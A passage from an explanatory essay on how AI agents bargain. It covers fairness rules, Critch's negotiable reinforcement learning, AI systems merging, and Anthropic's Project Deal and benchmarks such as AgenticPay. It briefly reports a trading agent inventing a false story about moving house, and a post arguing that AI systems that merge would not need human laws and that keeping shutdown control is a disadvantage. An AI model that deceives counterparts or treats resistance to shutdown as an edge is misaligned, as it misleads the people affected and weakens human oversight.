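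The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also benefits both agents here and raises B's saving from 3.43 to 4.17. It doesn't always satisfy this principle, though Stastny and colleagues list it as doing so. If the new road allowed a deal that saved A all 12 of its miles and B none, the rule would reduce B's saving to 3.27.

Maximising the combined savings doesn't single out a deal either, because every deal in the negotiation set saves 8 miles in total.

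None of these rules is clearly right. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules suit agents whose utilities nobody can compare, while the equal-gains rule is attractive when there is a common scale such as miles or money. All three start from what each agent would get without a deal, so they favour an agent that can manage well alone. A later section discusses whether that advantage should count.

### When each agent insists on its own rule

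Suppose A's owner has trained it to insist on equal driving, and B's owner has trained B to insist on equal gains. A proposes to save 7 miles and B proposes to save 4, but only 8 miles can be saved in total. If neither gives way, A drives 12 miles, B drives 6, and they save nothing. Accepting the other's rule would have saved A 4 miles, or B 1 mile.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules differ by only 0.57 of a mile, but two agents who each insist on a different one also lose the full 8-mile saving. Even two agents committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule might disagree. If A calculated the most it could hope for by including deals that B would refuse, it would get 12 miles instead of 8 and claim a saving of 5.33 miles.

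Both agents wanted a Pareto-optimal trade, and each proposed one, so they couldn't use Pareto optimality to choose between the proposals. The same was true of the full swap and the swap favouring A in the wetland and archive example.

### Experiments with independently trained agents

Stastny and colleagues call this problem "normative disagreement" and tested it with learning agents. They had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and then have them negotiate with each other. They say earlier experiments on learned negotiation had not used independently trained agents.

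In their simplest game, two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. The Nash rule selects a coin toss between the two concerts, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. In a symmetric version, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial rule selects the coin toss. The players can disagree about fairness only when their positions differ, as A's and B's do.

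A second game takes place on a grid with two kinds of coin. Both players have to step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Each player can also collect a "disagreement" coin of its own colour by itself. The players earn the most in total by always taking the cooperation coin, but a player who dislikes inequality would sometimes let the one who gains less take its own coin instead.

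The researchers used two training methods. In the first, LOLA, an agent accounts for how its own learning affects its opponent's. The second gives an agent an explicit welfare rule, such as maximising the agents' total reward, with or without a penalty for inequality. This agent cooperates according to its rule and punishes a partner that appears to defect. The researchers measured success on a scale where 0 means cooperation has failed and 1 means the outcome is the best possible by at least one of the rules in use, so an agent isn't marked down for preferring one reasonable rule to another.

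Independently trained agents usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents shared a rule and sharply when they didn't. The table shows grid game scores for agents with explicit rules. Rows give one player's rule and columns the other's, and "either" means that the agent can switch between the two rules.

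| | Total | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairs scored 0.12 and 0.92, depending on which player held which rule. A mismatch probably does harm only when each agent's rule favours that agent. If the disadvantaged player wants more equality and the other wants the largest total, the first takes its own coin and the second punishes it for defecting. If they swap rules, each is content with what the other offers. Similarly, if delivery agent A believed in equal gains and B in equal driving, A would ask for 4 miles and B for 1, leaving 3 miles over.

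Stastny and colleagues call agents that can switch rules "norm-adaptive". Such an agent starts with one rule from a list. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is following another rule on the list. If so, the agent picks a rule from the list again. It punishes only behaviour that no rule on the list explains. In the worst mismatch, making one agent adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made adaptive. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no rule in common.

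But a flexible agent can be exploited. If A will accept either equal driving or equal gains and B will accept only equal gains, they will settle on equal gains. Each owner then has a reason to send a stubborn agent, and two stubborn agents with different rules won't agree on a trade, so neither gains anything.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully remove this trade-off. Suppose A plays its part of a stable equal-driving arrangement and B plays its part of a stable equal-gains arrangement. A can't save more than the 4 miles it would get under B's rule. If it could, it would have a reason to break the equal-gains arrangement, and that arrangement would not be stable. By the same reasoning, B can't save more than 1 mile, so together they save at most 5 of the 8 miles. If an agent does better against partners with other rules, some partner must therefore be able to exploit it.

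These experiments show what happens when agents with different norms meet, but not how often training would produce such agents, because the researchers chose the rules and discarded some runs in which an agent trained to maximise the total had learned the more equal outcome. The agents also knew each other's exact payoffs, which makes it much easier to tell an honest disagreement from an attempt to cheat. The researchers suggest that future agents might deliberate together about which principles to use, as discussed in a later section.

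### Resisting unfair offers

A flexible agent needs protection against partners who only pretend to have a different idea of fairness. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposes one safeguard in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He considers two programs that play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code, so each knows in advance which bargains the other will accept. In each round, each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

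| Arrangement | Payoff to you | Payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Fair: both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Unfair: the other defects once | 9 | 14 |
| No deal: both always defect | 8 | 8 |

An agent that accepts any improvement on no deal would accept the unfair offer, since 9 is more than 8. But other agents would see this in its code and never offer it 12. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should obviously refuse the unfair offer.

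The agent doesn't have to refuse every unfair offer, though. Suppose it accepts with probability *p* and otherwise there is no deal. The other side then expects 14*p* + 8(1 − *p*). At *p* = 2/3 this equals 12, which is what it would get from the fair deal. So if the agent accepts at most two times in three, the other side gains nothing by making the unfair offer instead of the fair one. Accepting exactly two times in three gives the agent about 8.67 on average, compared with 8 if it always refuses.

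B could treat A's demand for equal driving in the same way. B thinks A should save 4 miles, but A wants to save 7. If B accepts four times in seven, A saves 4 miles on average and gains nothing by demanding more. If A asked only for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 4.57 miles, B could accept seven times in eight. Small disagreements about fairness would then rarely prevent a deal, but greedy demands often would.

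Yudkowsky's own proposal, which doesn't use chance, is that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the split the agent considers fair. If the other agent sincerely believes that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, accepting would reward it for its belief, since it would get 13 instead of the 12 you consider fair. But you could agree to 10 for you and 11 for it. You would both do better than the 8 you would each get without a deal, and the other agent would gain nothing by disagreeing with you.

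In the delivery example, B would accept a plan that saved A slightly less than 4 miles, and A would accept one that saved B slightly less than 1. They could agree on a partial exchange that saved A 3.9 miles and B 0.9, close to the limit of 4 and 1 that follows from Stastny and colleagues' argument. They would then drive 13.2 miles in total, compared with 10 under the best plan and 18 without an exchange.

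The agents waste more than 3 miles this way even if both are sincere. In exchange, B can follow its policy without knowing A's motives. If B made an exception for partners who seemed sincere, insincere partners would have a reason to pretend to be.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each agent exactly the share its partner considers fair, here 4 miles for A and 1 for B. This avoids even the small penalty in Yudkowsky's version. Another commenter objected that an agent's demands would then affect only its partner's payoff, so it could threaten its partner without losing anything itself. A small penalty gives both agents a reason to moderate their claims.

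Yudkowsky doesn't say how to find the fair outcome. He assumes a "magical" solution supplies it, because utilities have no natural common scale. An agent can therefore use his rule to defend its idea of fairness, but not to show that the idea is correct. If B adopted an absurdly selfish standard, it would refuse most reasonable offers under this rule. B would usually lose by this, so it has some reason to choose a standard that others are likely to share.

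The deterrent also depends on what deals the other side can make elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer is offered half as many paperclips at a less fair price. This doesn't penalize the buyer if another seller makes the same offer, because the buyer can accept both and get as many paperclips as before for less money. Similarly, if A could make the same partial exchange with several other delivery agents, A would lose very little from B's refusal to cooperate fully. B would have to consider those other deals when deciding how much to offer.

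## One machine with two owners who hold different beliefs

The two delivery agents disagreed about what was fair, but they agreed about the facts. Both knew that 10 miles of driving would be enough. Two parties who want to share a single AI system may also disagree about the facts, because each has its own expectations about what will happen once it is running.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together and a couple buying a robot. Either party can refuse and get its own system. The couple could end up with two robots carrying on their owners' arguments, and the nations could end up in an arms race in which neither has enough time to make its system safe. The parties will share a system only if each prefers it to having separate ones, which is their disagreement point.

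The owners negotiate over the machine's policy, a rule that fixes what it will do after anything it might observe. Each owner judges policies by their own values and beliefs, and a policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would look better to one owner without looking worse to the other. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch said Pareto optimality matters to him because an owner may walk away from a policy when a slightly better one, no worse for the other owner, would have kept them.

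### Fixed weights when the owners share beliefs

If the owners agree about the facts, a theorem by John Harsanyi, the economist who also analysed the concession method, describes every Pareto-optimal policy. Each one maximises the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the owners' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, neither of them negative. The owners then only have to bargain over the weights.

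To see why, we can plot every policy as a point on a graph, with one owner's expected utility on each axis. The machine can choose at random between any two policies, with any odds, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the points form a shape without dents. At any point on the shape's edge, you can lay a ruler so that the whole shape is on one side of it, and the ruler's slope gives the weights.

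In the wetland and archive example, a shared machine would choose "A serves B" if A had less than 7/13 of the total weight, and the swap favouring A if A had more. No weights would make it choose the full swap. This fits the earlier finding that a lottery between the other two outcomes is as good for A as the full swap and better for B.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch shows with a small example that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to find a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, Bob is 90% sure it will look green, and each knows what the other thinks.

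| Policy | Value to Alice, by her beliefs | Value to Bob, by his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Alice gets it if it looks red, Bob if it looks green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from it, and Bob also expects 27 by the same calculation with the colours reversed, so both prefer the bet to an even split.

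A machine with fixed weights won't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. So the machine gives Alice the cake if *r* is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, so the machine could choose between them based on the colour. Critch proves that even then, one owner would expect less than 27.

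### How control moves to the better predictor

Before the machine starts, Alice can work out what a policy is worth to her. She multiplies the probability she gives each observation the machine might make by what she would get after it, and adds up the results. Bob does the same with his own probabilities. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their two totals.

The machine can decide separately what to do after each observation, so it can maximise this sum one observation at a time. In the part of the sum that belongs to a given observation, each owner's utility is multiplied by the starting weight and also by the probability that the owner gave to that observation. Owner *j*'s current weight is therefore

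w_j × P_j(everything observed so far, given what the machine has done).

In Critch's theorem, the machine uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, and it gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predicted its observations. If the owners have the same beliefs, the machine always multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes and Harsanyi's result follows.

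With equal starting weights, the formula produces the bet on the cake.

| Colour seen | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Alice's share of the total | Who gets the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 90% | Alice |
| Green | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 10% | Bob |

Small differences in belief add up over time. Suppose the machine sees one cake after another, Alice always gives red a probability of 60%, and Bob always gives it 50%. If 60 of the first 100 cakes look red, Alice's share of the weight rises from 50% to 88%. If the pattern continues for 300 cakes, her share reaches 99.8%, although Bob was wrong by only ten percentage points. Bob would lose less of his share if he learned from the cakes, because his predictions would improve.

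Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a grid with two goals. The first owner wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ground was icy, so that a fifth of moves would fail. When moves always worked, the machine headed for goal 2 and, after eight successful moves, turned towards goal 1. The second owner had given those eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so that owner's weight relative to the first owner's had fallen to a sixth of its original size.

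On icy ground, the machine's first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

Bob still wants what he always wanted after the weight shifts, so the shift isn't deliberation in the sense used here. Alice was right about the robot's sensors, but that gives nobody a reason to think she deserves the cake more. The shift can still look like moral learning, because mathematically the machine behaves as if exactly one owner were right about both how the world works and which values are correct. Critch calls this a fiction, and suggests that people who act on a similar mixture might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

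### Agreement for opposite reasons

The bet on the cake is cooperation under the definition of trade, because each party expects the joint plan to leave them better off than an even split and neither has deceived the other. It is still cooperation even though one of them will end up with nothing. When the two self-driving cars tossed a coin for the Autobahn, one of them was also certain to lose.

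Unlike the cars, Alice and Bob disagree about the odds. Each likes the bet only because they think the other is wrong, and at least one of them must be wrong. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring in so much trade and technology that the old way of life will disappear, which they want. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation deciding whether to pay for it should give this agreement no weight. The organisation can rely only on the people's reasons, which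 conflict. It may still fund the bridge, but it needs some other ground for deciding. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a grimmer example in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Spurious agreement is common in theory. Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases of it under the standard theory of rational choice. A machine that runs for years on behalf of two such owners would regularly encounter it.

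Economists don't want to rule out every deal between people with different beliefs, because many of those deals are useful. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two exchanges that look identical mathematically. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Nobody would try to talk Alice and Bob out of their swap, because tastes can't be mistaken, but at least one of Ann and Bill has mistaken beliefs about the oil price.

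Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition. A deal counts as an improvement only if everyone wants it and there is some single belief under which they would all still want it. In one of their examples that passes, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but can't afford the risk of investing her own money. A venture capitalist who puts the chance at 30% provides $1 million in return for half of the profits. Both would still want the deal if they shared her estimate, because its purpose is to share a risk.

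The cake bet fails this condition because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to an even split. If both gave red a probability of *p*, Alice would prefer the bet only if 30*p* were more than 20, which requires *p* to be above 2/3, while Bob would prefer it only if *p* were below 1/3. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a different condition, that the deal must be better for everyone when judged by each person's beliefs. The cake bet fails this too, since by Alice's beliefs Bob can expect only 3 from the bet, compared with 20 from an even split.

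The bet also looks bad afterwards. Whatever the cake's colour, one owner has 30 and the other has 0, when they could have had 20 each. If their utilities are on the same scale, the bet has reduced their total welfare from 40 to 30. Each owner expected to gain 7, but only before anyone looked at the cake.

None of this makes Alice or Bob irrational. Critch's theorem is about what the owners would sign, and if Alice is 90% sure, she has a good reason to take the bet. Mongin's argument is about what an outside observer, such as a mediator or regulator, should conclude from the fact that both owners signed, which is poor evidence that the policy is good for them.

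### Critch's own reservations

In the 2017 paper, Critch writes that the owners must accept shifting weights or miss improvements they both want. He also acknowledges that Pareto optimality isn't enough on its own.

In the interview, he said that he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation and that the process it describes could lead to a lot of bad outcomes. He worried most that someone would misuse the formula by simply running it. People would sign up because the plan looked excellent by their own beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs would then lose a little more control at every step. He sees a trade-off between making cooperation more attractive at the start, through a policy full of bets, and being fair to people who were wrong. He doesn't claim to know the right balance.

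He would not simply ban such bets, because the alternative may be worse. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy their own robot and expect 22 from it. They would then reject an even split worth 20 but accept the bet worth 27. If having separate robots only wastes some money, letting them go their own ways would be better than keeping them together through a mistaken bet. If having separate systems means an arms race between nations, the bet could be worth making. But the stakes would also be far greater than a cake, since the loser could end up with no influence over a very powerful machine.

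Filan pointed out that people already accept institutions that reward better predictions, such as the stock market. Critch replied that not everyone accepts them, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests against the wealth of the richest 1%. Filan noted that an investor who knows little can still buy a fund that holds the whole market. Bob has a similar option. If he told the robot to use Alice's beliefs on his behalf, the weights would stay equal and he would get half the cake for certain. But he would want this only if he doubted his own judgement, because by his own beliefs he would be giving up 7.

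Even if both owners agree to a policy, the one who loses may later abandon it. Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing owner in the grid experiment would have expected at each step. That owner, who wanted goal 2, stayed hopeful until the machine turned away from it. The owner's expectations then fell sharply, and they would be tempted to end the arrangement. A policy that both owners preferred at the start therefore still needs something to hold the loser to it, as any bet does.

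### Would sharing evidence first remove the gain?

Alice and Bob might disagree only because they have seen different things. Alice may have watched the robot in the kitchen, while Bob tested it in the garage. If they compared notes and both concluded that red and green were equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them, so they would split the cake. If they both became 90% sure of red, Bob would refuse the bet. Even partial agreement could be enough to prevent the bet. If they start with equal weights and Alice is as sure of red as Bob is of green, the machine bets only if each is more than two thirds sure.

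So sharing evidence can remove the gain entirely, but the owners don't lose by it, because they have more between them if they split the cake than if they bet on it.

Mongin describes a case where people can correct a mistake just by hearing each other's conclusions. Two people each draw a ball from an urn where, say, one ball in ten is white, and then replace it. Each sees only their own ball. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the other ball is probably black, so if both have drawn white, they will give the same wrong answer, that the balls probably don't match. Once each hears the other's answer, they can work out that both balls are white.

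A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann generalises this. Two rational people who started from the same probabilities must still agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Critch's theorem assumes that the owners' current beliefs are common knowledge, so if the owners are rational and still disagree, they must have started from different probabilities.

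Critch thinks people often start with different beliefs because of their genes, culture and education, so some disagreement could remain however much evidence they share. Gilboa and colleagues take the large volume of trading in financial markets as a sign that people keep disagreeing. But Critch also told Filan that when a disagreement seems to persist, a longer conversation always uncovers some confusion or missing information. If he is right, the situation his theorem describes should be rare, and most of the bets a real machine settled would be between people who hadn't talked enough.

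The owners may not want to talk, though. If Alice knows from the robot's sensor readings that the cake will look red, the bet is worth 30 to her. If she tells Bob, he will no longer accept it, and she can expect only half. Critch acknowledges that information sharing is "completely missing" from the work. The 2017 paper suggests that an owner could give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, and in the interview he hoped that researchers would design ways for institutions to share what they know before they share a machine.

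### Lying about beliefs

A machine that settles bets also has to find out what its owners believe, and they have a reason to lie. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to be only 50% sure. If the cake looks red, her weight is still five times Bob's, and she gets all of it. If it looks green, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.45. She then has 36% of the total weight, which is enough for the machine to split the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob, who told the truth, expects 18 by his own beliefs.

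The table shows what each owner expects, with Alice first.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners lie and the robot splits the cake. A robot given false beliefs would make worse decisions about everything else, though an outside observer might be pleased with the split.

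Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his theorem leaves open. He also expects an owner to exaggerate how well they could do alone, to get a larger starting weight.

### Merging instead of bargaining

If the owners are themselves AI systems, they could hand everything over to the machine they share instead of remaining separate from it. The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed this in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will miss opportunities because it doesn't know what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to keep its managers and staff working towards its goals.

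Dai argues that AI systems wouldn't have this last problem. Two of them could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then transfer all their information and property to it. The new system would have no private aims to restrain. The wetland and archive agents, for example, would no longer have to worry that one would withhold its labour after the other had done its share. Dai suggests that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one for this reason.

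He discusses beliefs briefly, in a closing note, where he has the merged system average the founders' probabilities as well as their utilities. If Alice and Bob were AI systems and merged on equal terms, the merged system would give red a probability of 50% and split the cake. By Critch's theorem this isn't Pareto-optimal, because both founders would have preferred the bet. But it avoids the kind of deal that Gilboa and colleagues object to. Founders who insist on Pareto optimality, judged by their own beliefs, would have to build the bet into the merged system.

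Verification is another difficulty. Dai thinks it is much easier to check a new system during its construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. That is plausible for a program with its goal written in one place, but much less so for a large neural network, whose aims nobody can yet reliably read from its parameters. Each founder must also make sure that the other has handed over everything and hasn't kept a copy of itself running elsewhere. Systems that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. Dai asks who would do the checking once only two groups were left.

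Misreporting is at least as serious in a merger as it is for a shared machine. A founder that multiplied its utilities by ten before the merger would shift every later decision in its favour, as in the delegation games, and the other founder would no longer exist to object. In repeated trade, by contrast, an agent that discovers it has been cheated can stop trading.

The founders also still have to argue about fairness once, when they choose the weights. A weighted sum is also a crude way to record what they agree on. Suppose the two delivery agents merged and could divide the 10 miles between their vans however they liked. With equal weights, every division has the same score, so the weights don't determine which to choose. If A's weight were even slightly larger, the merged system would make B's van drive all 10 miles, although B could have done its own deliveries in 6. Critch notes both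 problems in his own framework. One remedy he suggests is to alter the utilities slightly so that the frontier is curved and each choice of weights picks out a single point.

A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AI systems that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on those laws to protect their property. It also argues that a system that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. If merging gave AI systems a large advantage, developers who kept that control would be at a disadvantage against those who gave it up.

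## Project Deal: AI agents that trade for people

Unlike AI systems that merge, agents that act for separate people still have to bargain with each other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which such agents traded real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran the market among its staff in December 2025, and Claude agents did all the buying and selling.

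Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participating employees for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. Each participant also had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card after adding what the agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent.

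The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system, where a program gave them turns at random. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human approved the deals or stepped in once trading began. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

Anthropic ran four markets at once with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants completed a survey about all four markets before learning that the real one was an all-Opus market. They then met to exchange the goods.

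In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. They haggled in ordinary language instead of following a fixed procedure like the delivery agents' rounds of concessions. One agent spoke as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had asked. Another had permission to buy itself a present and chose 19 ping-pong balls. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog, although one of the agents made up a story about having just moved house.

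Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged about 4, the midpoint. When Anthropic asked, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

### Opus against Haiku

Anthropic compared the two models on 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

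Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes this good evidence that the model affected the price. But the agents chose their own deals, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

People with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

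This evidence is weaker than it looks. If 1 on the fairness scale meant "unfair to the seller" and 7 meant "unfair to the buyer", bad deals for Haiku sellers and bad deals for Haiku buyers would cancel out in the average. A sample of 28 people is also too small to distinguish a modest preference for Opus from no preference. Still, neither figure shows clear dissatisfaction, and a person who sells a lamp for $3 too little has no obvious way of finding out.

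Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between models.

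Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up to Project Deal. Agents swapped books on behalf of employees at six offices, and Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions to how well an agent negotiated.

### Value created and value moved

A "successful" trade can mean one that creates a lot of value or one in which your side gets most of it. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. (Both limits are invented, but the prices are the real ones.)

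| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Haiku sells for $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |
| Opus sells for $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |

The sale creates $50 of value because the bike goes from someone who values it at $30 to someone who values it at $80. Using Opus instead of Haiku moves $27 from the buyer to the seller without creating any more value. Every price from $30 to $80 is Pareto-optimal, so the better bargainer can't find a price that both the buyer and the seller would prefer to $38.

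A better agent can create value in other ways, such as finding a buyer a weaker one would have missed. For example, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several agents bid for it, while a Haiku agent sold it for $35. If the Opus agent's buyer wanted the ruby more than the Haiku agent's buyer did, the Opus sale created more value as well as bringing in more money.

People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Some of these extra deals may not have happened otherwise, and Opus agents may have taken others from Haiku agents. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186, while the other three averaged about 199, so the all-Opus market at least didn't produce unusually many.

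The price estimates also suggest that much of the advantage would disappear if everyone had the better model. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's new agent would raise the price by $2.68 and the buyer's would lower it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. If Opus cost each side $1 more per deal, each would gain by paying for it whatever the other did, but if both paid, both would be worse off than if neither did. This would be another prisoner's dilemma, unless the better agents also created enough value to cover their cost.

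### The second snowboard

When participants came to exchange their goods, one man found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had guessed his tastes accurately but had no information about his belongings.

The seller presumably gained by getting money for an unwanted snowboard. The buyer probably didn't, since a second identical board is worth much less to most people than the first, though he may have enjoyed the joke or been able to resell the board. An agreement between two agents on a price therefore doesn't show that both of their principals gained.

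In the terms of delegation games, the buyer's agent cooperated well with the other agent but failed its principal. Finding out what a principal wants may be the harder part of a trading agent's job. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with one the participant's agent made after a five-minute chat. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%. It attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their participants, and thinks they traded well given what they knew. An extra question or a chance to approve the purchase would probably have helped the man with two snowboards more than a better negotiator would have.

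### A friendly market

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and some cared about more than the price. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers or competing companies might give their agents very different instructions and try to trick other agents into revealing secrets or taking actions their owners hadn't authorised. The participants were also spending money Anthropic had given them, so a bad purchase may have bothered them less than if the money had been their own.

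Anthropic was studying its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that people benefit from more capable ones. It did publish its statistical methods and the results that weren't significant. But it compared only two of its own models, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would do against another company's agents.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the outcome was Pareto optimal. The agents made 186 deals, with more than 500 items on offer. Perhaps nobody wanted the remaining items, or perhaps the agents missed dozens of trades that would have benefited both sides. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to know how much every participant valued every item.

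### Contracts with a known frontier

Researchers can calculate the frontier if they invent the preferences themselves. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Chats to Markets* for AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks involving online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as lease length or delivery speed. Each agent knows how much its own side values each term, but not how much the other side does.

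Let *V* be what the buyer would pay before any extra terms and *C* the seller's cost. If the price is *p*, and the other terms are worth *x* to the buyer and *y* to the seller, the two sides gain

buyer: V − p + x

seller: p − C + y

The total is V − C + x + y. The price cancels out, so it only moves value between the two sides, while the other terms can create value.

Suppose each extra month a tenant commits to is worth $40 to the landlord, because finding a new tenant is expensive, and costs the tenant $10 in lost flexibility. Extending the lease from six months to twelve is then worth $240 to the landlord and costs the tenant $60, a net gain of $180 that two agents would miss if they negotiated only the rent. If the landlord also takes $150 off the total rent, each side gains $90.

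In AgenticPay, agents often missed such gains. Each model negotiated with copies of itself. More than 90% of negotiations ended before the time limit, but the agreed contracts captured on average only 57–67% of the greatest possible total, depending on the model. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often came within five percentage points of the frontier, in 21.2% of its agreements. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%.

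Even fewer agreements were both efficient and fair, at 8.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.1% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues counted a deal as fair if the product of the two sides' shares of the possible total was at least 0.20. An equal split on the frontier scores 0.25, and a split of 72% to 28% still passes. Even by this lenient standard, about three in five of Claude's agreements near the frontier were too lopsided.

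Liu and colleagues conclude that current models have learned to negotiate but not to create value. That may be too harsh, because the researchers told the agents to keep their preferences confidential. A landlord's agent that can't say how much a long lease matters will struggle to find a tenant who would accept one in return for lower rent. Some of the lost value may therefore result from secrecy, which protects an agent's share but makes it harder to increase the total.

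### A supply contract measured against theory

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a negotiation with less private information. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. Both know everything else about the problem, including the formulas for their profits.

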